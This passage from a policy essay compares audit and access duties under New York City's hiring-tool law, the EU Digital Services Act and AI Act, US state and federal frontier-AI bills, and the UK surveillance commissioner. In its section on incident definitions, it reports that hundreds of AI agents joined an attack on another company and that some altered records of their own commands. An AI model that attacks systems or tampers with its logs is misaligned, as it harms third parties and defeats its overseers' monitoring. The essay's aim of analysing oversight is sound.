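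The ratio is not very informative when the sample is small. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is again 0.80, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. The rules therefore let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling makes the ratio more precise but can hide what happens at one company. If a vendor's clients together select 50% of 5,000 men and 45% of 5,000 women, the published ratio is 0.90. One small client might have selected 20 of 40 men and 10 of 40 women, a ratio of 0.50, and nobody could see this from the summary.

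If there is too little historical data for a meaningful result, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work at the audit firm Eticas, studied published audits while building software to automate them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they call the city's tests a minimum set and include the reliability of the data and which groups it covers among the problems that other legislators should address.

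The employer must post the summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know, and the date the employer began using the tool. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualities it assesses. The employer doesn't have to publish the auditor's full report or file it with the city.

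### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, under 5% in each case. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

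Wright and colleagues explain that these figures don't prove widespread violations, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion or report it to anyone. An employer with no audit on its website may therefore be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

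The same discretion may skew which audits employers publish. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.80. Hiring software in the city may really produce such similar results across groups, but an employer with a poor ratio has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. A published ratio of 0.50 could help a rejected candidate sue, while the city's fines start at no more than $500. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to the tools whose audits employers didn't post.

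If every employer above a certain size had to state whether it used such a tool, and give its reasons for any tool it considered exempt, a missing statement would itself be a breach. The city could also check the reasons employers gave.

### The State Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

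The clearest evidence came from a second review of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among them, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. Those cases are unconfirmed partly for the reason Wright and colleagues gave. But the department can ask employers how they use their software, so it has less excuse for uncertainty than students reading employers' websites.

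The department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Complaints are unlikely to reveal these breaches, because candidates who never learn that software screened them have no reason to complain.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the review's "significant enforcement gaps" in a briefing for employers. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study may inform a later reform, but it doesn't oblige employers to disclose more about their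 software now.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) imposes special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures to reduce them. They also have duties that are easier to check, such as telling users why they removed a post. Article 37 requires each service to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

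Article 37 gives auditors much stronger rights than Local Law 144 does. The platform must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their oral and written questions, and it must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. An auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result.

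The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a platform to give its auditor, before the audit begins, a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms and how they interact. The auditor can then request any other data needed, including personal data, and must get access without undue delay to computer systems, testing environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. The regulation doesn't name model weights or activations, but an auditor who needed them could argue that they fall under "all data necessary for the performance of the audit".

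The regulation also encourages auditors to use this access. An auditor may run tests, including adversarial ones, in a simulated environment or on the live service, and may collect information that the platform never documented. The platform must not influence the choice of methods, even through the contract. The contract must list the obligations under audit and set out a procedure for settling disputes, and the auditor must attach it to the report. Readers can therefore see the terms of the audit, which they usually can't when an evaluator tests an AI system.

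For each obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. If the auditor couldn't examine something or reach an opinion, they must explain why in the report. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails 4 obligations out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. Where the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends remedies. Within a month, the platform must adopt an "implementation report" in which it accepts each recommendation or justifies refusing it.

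### A public version and a full version

The platform sends the complete audit report to the European Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. Article 42 gives the platform three months from receiving the report to publish it, together with its risk assessment and its response to the auditor. The Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* lists four grounds on which the platform may remove information from the public version: confidentiality, the security of the service, public security, and harm to users.

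The Commission interprets confidentiality narrowly. Information qualifies only if few people know it, its disclosure would cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in publication. If an audit report stated how much weight a video platform gives each signal when ranking videos, the platform might be able to remove the exact figures, but it couldn't remove a finding that it had failed to assess the weights' effect on children merely because the finding was embarrassing. The platform must justify each removal to the authorities, and the Commission may treat an unjustified removal as a breach of the Act.

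This arrangement would have changed the dispute over Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment. Under Article 42, a platform can withhold commercially sensitive evidence from the public but not from the regulator. The public still has to trust the regulator to check the redactions, because the platform gives its reasons for them only to the authorities and the Act doesn't require the auditor to publish a redaction statement.

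| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Employer or software vendor | Platform |
| Auditor's right of access | None in the law | Data, systems, staff and premises |
| What the public gets | Dates, data source, selection rates and impact ratios | Audit report and platform's response, without confidential material |
| What the authorities get automatically | Nothing | Full reports, with reasons for each removal |
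| Duty after a bad result | None under this law | Platform must adopt the remedies or justify refusing them |

The public version of an EU audit also comes out long after the conduct it covers. X (2025) published an audit covering August 2024 to June 2025. The reports for that round came out at the end of November 2025, when the earliest conduct under review was about fifteen months old. A New York employer, by contrast, can post its ratios as soon as it has them, and must post them before it uses the tool.

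### Results since 2024

Platforms published the first audit reports, covering 19 services, in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them with the second round, which covered 23. KPMG is one of the auditors, so its figures partly describe its own work.

In 2024, auditors gave 16 of the 19 services a negative overall opinion. Only Wikipedia had no negative conclusion on any obligation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the auditor gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. Temu and XNXX had not published their audit reports by December 2025, but the Commission had designated them later than the others, so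 they may still have had time.

Most individual obligations passed. Negative conclusions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79% and the rest were positive with comments. These shares add up to 100% without the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. They therefore overstate how much the auditors approved, particularly on the most important duties. KPMG's breakdown for 2025 shows the difference:

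| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect children (Article 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |
| Tell people promptly what became of their report of illegal content (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

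Auditors were harshest on obligations that could be checked against records, such as telling the person who reported a post what the platform had decided. They mostly approved with comments on obligations that required judgement, such as taking reasonable steps against risks to elections or public health.

The totals also depend on how auditors write up their work. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions to the largest share of any service. Its performance may have worsened, but its auditor graded whole articles of the Act, and KPMG counted one bad grade against every obligation in the article. Auditors also treated similar situations differently. One gave X an overall negative opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations, although KPMG found no negative conclusion on any single obligation. Another gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion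 for the same reason.

Platforms were still publishing the third round on 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), so there is no full count yet. In this round, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. FTI had access and its finding was published, but only a regulator can make Pornhub change.

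### The quality of the audits

Auditors have used their access less than the law allows. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found little sign that auditors had tested the platforms ambitiously. EY, for example, recorded that it had "inspected a submission" to Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and had seen that a receipt went out. EY didn't say in its report how many kinds of submission it tried, or from which devices or accounts. Under an earlier German law, by contrast, testers had sent platforms large numbers of complaints and watched what happened.

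Holznagel gives the example of recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. In its report on YouTube, EY says that algorithms may not work consistently or as intended, and that it therefore gives no assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Financial auditors often limit their assurance in this way. But a platform's main risks may come from its algorithms, so an audit with this limitation omits much of what the public wanted to know, even though the auditor has a right to examine those systems.

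Many auditors also avoided saying what the law requires. The Act obliges platforms to act against users who "frequently" post illegal content, but doesn't define the word. Facebook set its own threshold, starting with a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Such an audit can establish that Facebook follows its own rule, but not whether the rule is strict enough.

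The Commission's regulation is partly responsible, because it requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform supplies. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the required result is "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that this should apply only to measurements, since the auditor's task under the Act is to assess compliance with the law. On either reading, "positive with comments" can hide a serious disagreement, and it was the most common result for the systemic risk duties in 2025.

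Audit results are also hard to compare across platforms. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how the auditors of eight platforms handled a single obligation, to let users label their posts as advertising, and found significant variation in how they documented compliance. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss the strengths and weaknesses of various methods for auditing systemic risks. A review of documents and a test with dummy accounts, for example, may lead to different answers. Without a common method, readers can't tell whether a platform got a better grade because it complied better or because its audit was easier to pass.

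Outside researchers have to judge the audits from the public versions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studies what auditors wrote about recommender systems on platforms including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It uses non-confidential reports so that others can repeat the analysis. Some of the missing detail may therefore be in the versions that regulators hold. Redaction can't explain all of the missing detail, however, since the auditors openly disclaimed any opinion on the algorithms.

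### Obligations under investigation

Auditors deliberately left some of the largest gaps. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations in the first round, and KPMG left out six of TikTok's, because the Commission was already investigating compliance with them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong. The auditors say the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert thinks they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

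The stated reason would justify withholding a conclusion on any obligation, because an auditor can never be sure that nobody else has better evidence. The Act contains no exemption for obligations under investigation. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and had put no limits on the audit, so a lack of access didn't cause the gap. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice, so auditors had little reason to stop.

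Investigations can last for years. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In December 2026, its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the provisional view that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over four annual risk assessments. EY had declined to give a conclusion on those assessments. An auditor who had examined them on their merits might have warned the public in 2024.

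### Platforms that choose and pay their auditors

FTI Consulting audited X in the first round and assessed how the platform handled systemic risks, even though the Commission was investigating the subject. FTI was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. According to Albert, it found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X said that it had carried out a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it.

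X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the law meant, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusions on matters under investigation. In early December 2025, soon after BDO's report came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of transparency duties that it had been investigating since 2023.

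The change of auditor doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI. The Act allows platforms to change auditors, and other EU audit rules require rotation because an auditor can grow too close to a client. Only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds. But X could predict from the industry guidance that BDO would stay silent on points where FTI had criticised X, and other auditors can see that X replaced FTI. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove this pressure, because a platform can still reward or punish an auditor through the next year's contract.

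Auditors don't always defer to the platforms that pay them. They gave most platforms a negative overall opinion, and FTI has criticised Pornhub two years in a row without losing the work. Being paid by the client probably leads auditors to avoid hard questions more than it leads them to answer easy ones falsely. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so the habits these firms share also influenced the audits more than any single client's preferences did.

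A regulator could choose the auditor while the platform still paid. Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to this because it lets the regulator, Ofcom, commission a report from a "skilled person", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes. Ofcom would then decide whether to use an auditor again after a critical report. A less drastic reform of the EU system would let platforms keep choosing their auditors but require the Commission's consent before a platform could drop one that had reached negative conclusions.

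The European Commission opened a review of the Digital Services Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027. Its publication *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions for particular attention, but not those on audits.

According to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so the audit rules will soon apply to OpenAI. Under the regulation's timetable, the company should receive its first audit report by about the end of 2027 and publish it by early 2028. OpenAI will choose the auditor, who will have a legal right to access the company's relevant data, systems and staff. The audit will cover OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act, not those under the EU AI Act.

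## Audit and access duties in laws on frontier AI

The audits that OpenAI must commission under the Digital Services Act will not cover the main risks METR studies, such as AI agents that escape their developer's control. Other laws deal with those risks, but as of December 2026 none in force in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to hire an independent auditor to examine them. EU officials can themselves demand access to a model. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while California and New York rely on what developers publish and report.

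### The European Commission's power to examine a model

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into line.

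Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, conduct its own evaluations of them. It can do so when the documents it has requested don't show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of that panel, to carry out the evaluations.

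The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons and a deadline. Article 92 doesn't mention model weights or staff, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute welcomed access powers that cover every level of access the company gives its own employees.

If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

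By early December 2026, four months after enforcement began, the Commission was not publicly known to have used Article 92. The public might not hear of an evaluation straight away, because the article doesn't require the Commission to announce it or publish the result. The Act deals mainly with models that companies put on the EU market. It is less certain how far the Act applies to models kept inside a company, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

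### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for a company to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

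The appendix allows a company to do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early enough and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Signatories must give external evaluators adequate access, information and time. They must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs, or the model's answers, without permission. This partly addresses Casper and colleagues' concern that a developer who knows the tests can patch the model's answers to them.

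External evaluators under the Code test the model but don't check whether the company as a whole follows its safety policy, so their work is narrower than METR's assessments inside Anthropic. Each company also sets its own levels of acceptable risk, but must justify them to the AI Office.

The AI Office receives a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. The report covers the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and includes the external evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no external evaluator took part, the company must explain why.

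The public is entitled to much less. A signatory must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires a platform to publish the auditor's own report without the confidential parts.

### Published policies and incident reports in California and New York

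California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require developers to use any. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days.

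New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' own assessments with the independent verification that Illinois will require.

A developer that breaks its published framework can face a fine, but only if someone discovers the violation. For example, if a company skips a test that its framework requires before it gives a model to its own staff, the state may learn of it only from an employee or after an accident. Both California and Illinois protect employees who report such dangers. An annual audit would also make someone responsible for looking for violations.

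### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count as a critical safety incident

SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Illinois uses nearly the same definition, which has four parts:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
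2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

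About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company, which most people would call a loss of control. But the third part did not apply, because no death or injury was reported. The damage was also far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The fourth part is more debatable. Some agents had altered the record of their own commands, and the cybersecurity test they were taking was not obviously designed to provoke deception. But the investigators found only small experiments with the records, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that these did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

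Because of the injury requirement, developers do not have to report every minor fault. But a state can also miss the most instructive incidents, where a model gets past its limits and by luck hurts nobody. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The law covers developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds that California uses for its main duties.

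Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. Unlike the Digital Services Act, SB 315 sets no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client, and it doesn't expressly bar auditors from selling the developer other services.

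The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This clearly covers documents, but the Act doesn't mention the model, the live systems or staff interviews. An auditor who wanted to start an agent session and check whether it appeared in the monitoring records would have to argue that this access counted as "materials", and the Act provides no procedure for settling the dispute.

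The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls for embedded assessments, to protect the company's intellectual property.

The audit covers all the duties in the Act's section on frameworks. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information the auditor read, and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

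That section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit covers more than the developer's own promises. An Illinois auditor could ask, for example, whether Anthropic's public statement in August about its research speedup was misleading. Anthropic could answer that the Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

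### Who sees the Illinois report

The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

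State officials can request access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. If an Illinois audit contained the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, the attorney general could be in much the same position as the UK committee that asked for the full text. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, which would preserve it for a lawsuit.

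The developer also writes the explanation of the redactions. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to tell readers that a redaction changed the meaning of the report. METR has this right under the voluntary terms it published in October 2026, which protect readers better than the Illinois law on this point.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, small sums for companies with revenue in the billions. The Act doesn't require a developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. However, a developer violates the Act if it fails to follow its own framework, so an audit report that describes such a failure gives the attorney general much of the evidence for a case.

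### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. The last step listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees that day. Saxena reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

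The bill would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. The very largest would also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Both requirements would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
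|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Standard | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
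| Access named in the text | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Reports | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Unredacted report | Stays with the developer | Developer sends it to the Under Secretary | Verifier sends it to the Under Secretary |

The bill is not entirely consistent about who gets the unredacted annual audit report. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, but the redaction rules require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form.

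Under verification, the developer would have much less control over the report. The verifier would send it to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any material limit on its access. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to judge whether this response was enough, and the Under Secretary would receive its opinion.

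The public would still get a redacted copy. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought a redaction too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it against the unredacted text and decide within 30 days. Neither Illinois nor the contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI provide for an outside official to settle such disputes.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

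The bill's definition of a critical safety incident also drops the injury requirement for theft of weights and loss of control. OpenAI would therefore very probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The report would have gone to the Under Secretary in confidence, and Congress would later have received only anonymised totals.

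The bill could replace the Illinois audit requirement before any audit has taken place under it. Its sponsors want to stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

### A developer's own policy or an outside standard

The annual audits in both texts mainly test whether developers keep promises they wrote themselves. This is practical because auditors have no accepted outside criteria to use instead, and technical tests written into law could be obsolete within a year, while a company can update its policy as its models change. A policy can also be specific enough to give a clear result. If a company promises to monitor every internal agent session, an auditor with the logs can establish whether it does.

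A careful company can get a worse result than a careless one when each is audited against its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to monitor 99% of agent sessions and monitors 97%, while another promises "appropriate monitoring" and monitors 40%. The first has deviated from its framework, while the second can argue that it complied because 40% was appropriate.

Some companies' policies contain promises that an auditor could hardly show had been broken. Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' commitments to use outside evaluators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to do so "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Companies can also avoid breaching a policy by weakening it first. Illinois allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

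The first audits under the Digital Services Act had the same weakness, because auditors often accepted a platform's own definitions. An outside standard would let readers compare companies and stop a developer from passing an audit by promising little. It would also let the auditor report that a company had followed its policy but that the policy was inadequate.

The standard in the FRONTIER Act is very hard to apply. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the verifier expects benefits worth $200 billion and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will contribute to a disaster that kills 10 million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss of 10,000 lives is worth $100 billion, and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $250 billion and the model fails. Nobody can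 measure such probabilities precisely enough to tell the two cases apart. The test also permits more catastrophic risk as a model becomes more useful.

Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve them when granting the licence. A developer could then choose the licensed verifier with the easiest tests. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies.

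The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it also reduces the financial risk of careless work.

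An outside standard also depends on the government office that licenses the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the department's existing AI testing centre had no permanent leader in November 2026. A weak or politically compliant office could license lenient verifiers, whose approval would look more authoritative than a company's own assurances.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company against both its own policies and outside standards. The FRONTIER Act would combine the two more simply, without weighing benefits against catastrophes. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework and review those requirements at least once a year. A regulator could require, for instance, that each framework state what share of internal agent activity the company monitors. The company would choose the figure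 and defend it publicly, and the auditor would check it against the logs. This wouldn't guarantee that the figure was high enough, but auditors could start these checks with their existing methods.

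## The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official read evidence about AI developers that the public cannot see. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has had a similar role in overseeing surveillance since 2017. The Commissioner has a legal right to see the intelligence agencies' secret records and reports on their conduct every year. Even so, MI5, the domestic security service, let a serious failing continue for years before telling the Commissioner, and later gave his office false information about an informant.

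Investigatory powers are legal powers to gather information about people covertly, including by intercepting calls and messages, hacking devices, following suspects and using informants. They also cover the collection of communications data, which show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The intelligence agencies may also keep "bulk personal datasets", in which most entries concern people of no interest to them.

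Separate commissioners used to oversee interception, the intelligence services and police surveillance. Part 8 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, *Oversight arrangements*, abolished their offices and gave their work to one Commissioner. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) now oversees more than 600 public authorities. IPCO's *Inspections* groups them into intelligence agencies, police and other law enforcement, local councils, prisons, the departments that grant warrants, and others.

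The office also approves the use of these powers in advance. For the most intrusive ones, a minister usually has to approve a warrant, and one of the Commissioner's judges then has to approve the minister's decision. IPCO calls this the "double lock". If the judge refuses, the minister can ask the Commissioner to decide, but cannot appeal further. IPCO authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Nearly all were applications for communications data, which IPCO's staff can approve without a judge.

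Having the same office approve warrants and inspect their use has a disadvantage, because a finding that an agency misused a warrant may reflect badly on the judge who approved it. But it also gives the agency more reason to act on the inspectors' findings, since it will soon need the same office to approve its next warrant.

### Judges, inspectors and technical advisers

The Prime Minister appoints the Commissioner and the other judges, called Judicial Commissioners. All must hold or have held high judicial office, and the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the judiciary must jointly recommend them. They serve for three years and can be reappointed. Both Houses of Parliament must vote to remove one early, unless the judge goes bankrupt, receives a prison sentence or is disqualified as a company director.

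Sir Brian Leveson has been Commissioner since 2019. In October 2024 he reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and each one's commitment from 90 to 80 days a year, which cut the total from 1,350 days to 1,040. His office, IPCO, says this did not reduce the service for authorisations. About 150 staff support the judges, including the inspectors, who do most of the record checking.

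The office does not control its own budget. The Home Secretary decides, after consulting the Commissioner, what staff, premises and equipment are necessary and must provide them, and the Treasury must approve the number of staff. The Home Secretary runs the Home Office, which is one of the departments the Commissioner inspects. For 2025–26, the office received £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

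The Act also requires a Technology Advisory Panel, because judges and former police officers may not know how a database works. The panel advises the Commissioner and ministers on how changes in technology affect investigatory powers, and on how to use those powers with less intrusion on privacy. The Commissioner appoints its members and cannot delegate the choice. The panel can't give agencies orders, but the Commissioner must describe the panel's work in the annual report.

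### The right to documents and systems

Section 229 of the Act requires the Commissioner to keep the use of investigatory powers under review, "including by way of audit, inspection and investigation". Under section 235, anyone who holds or has held a post in a public authority must give the Commissioner whatever documents and information he requires for this work. Telecommunications companies subject to the Act have the same duty. Section 235 contains no exception for secret material.

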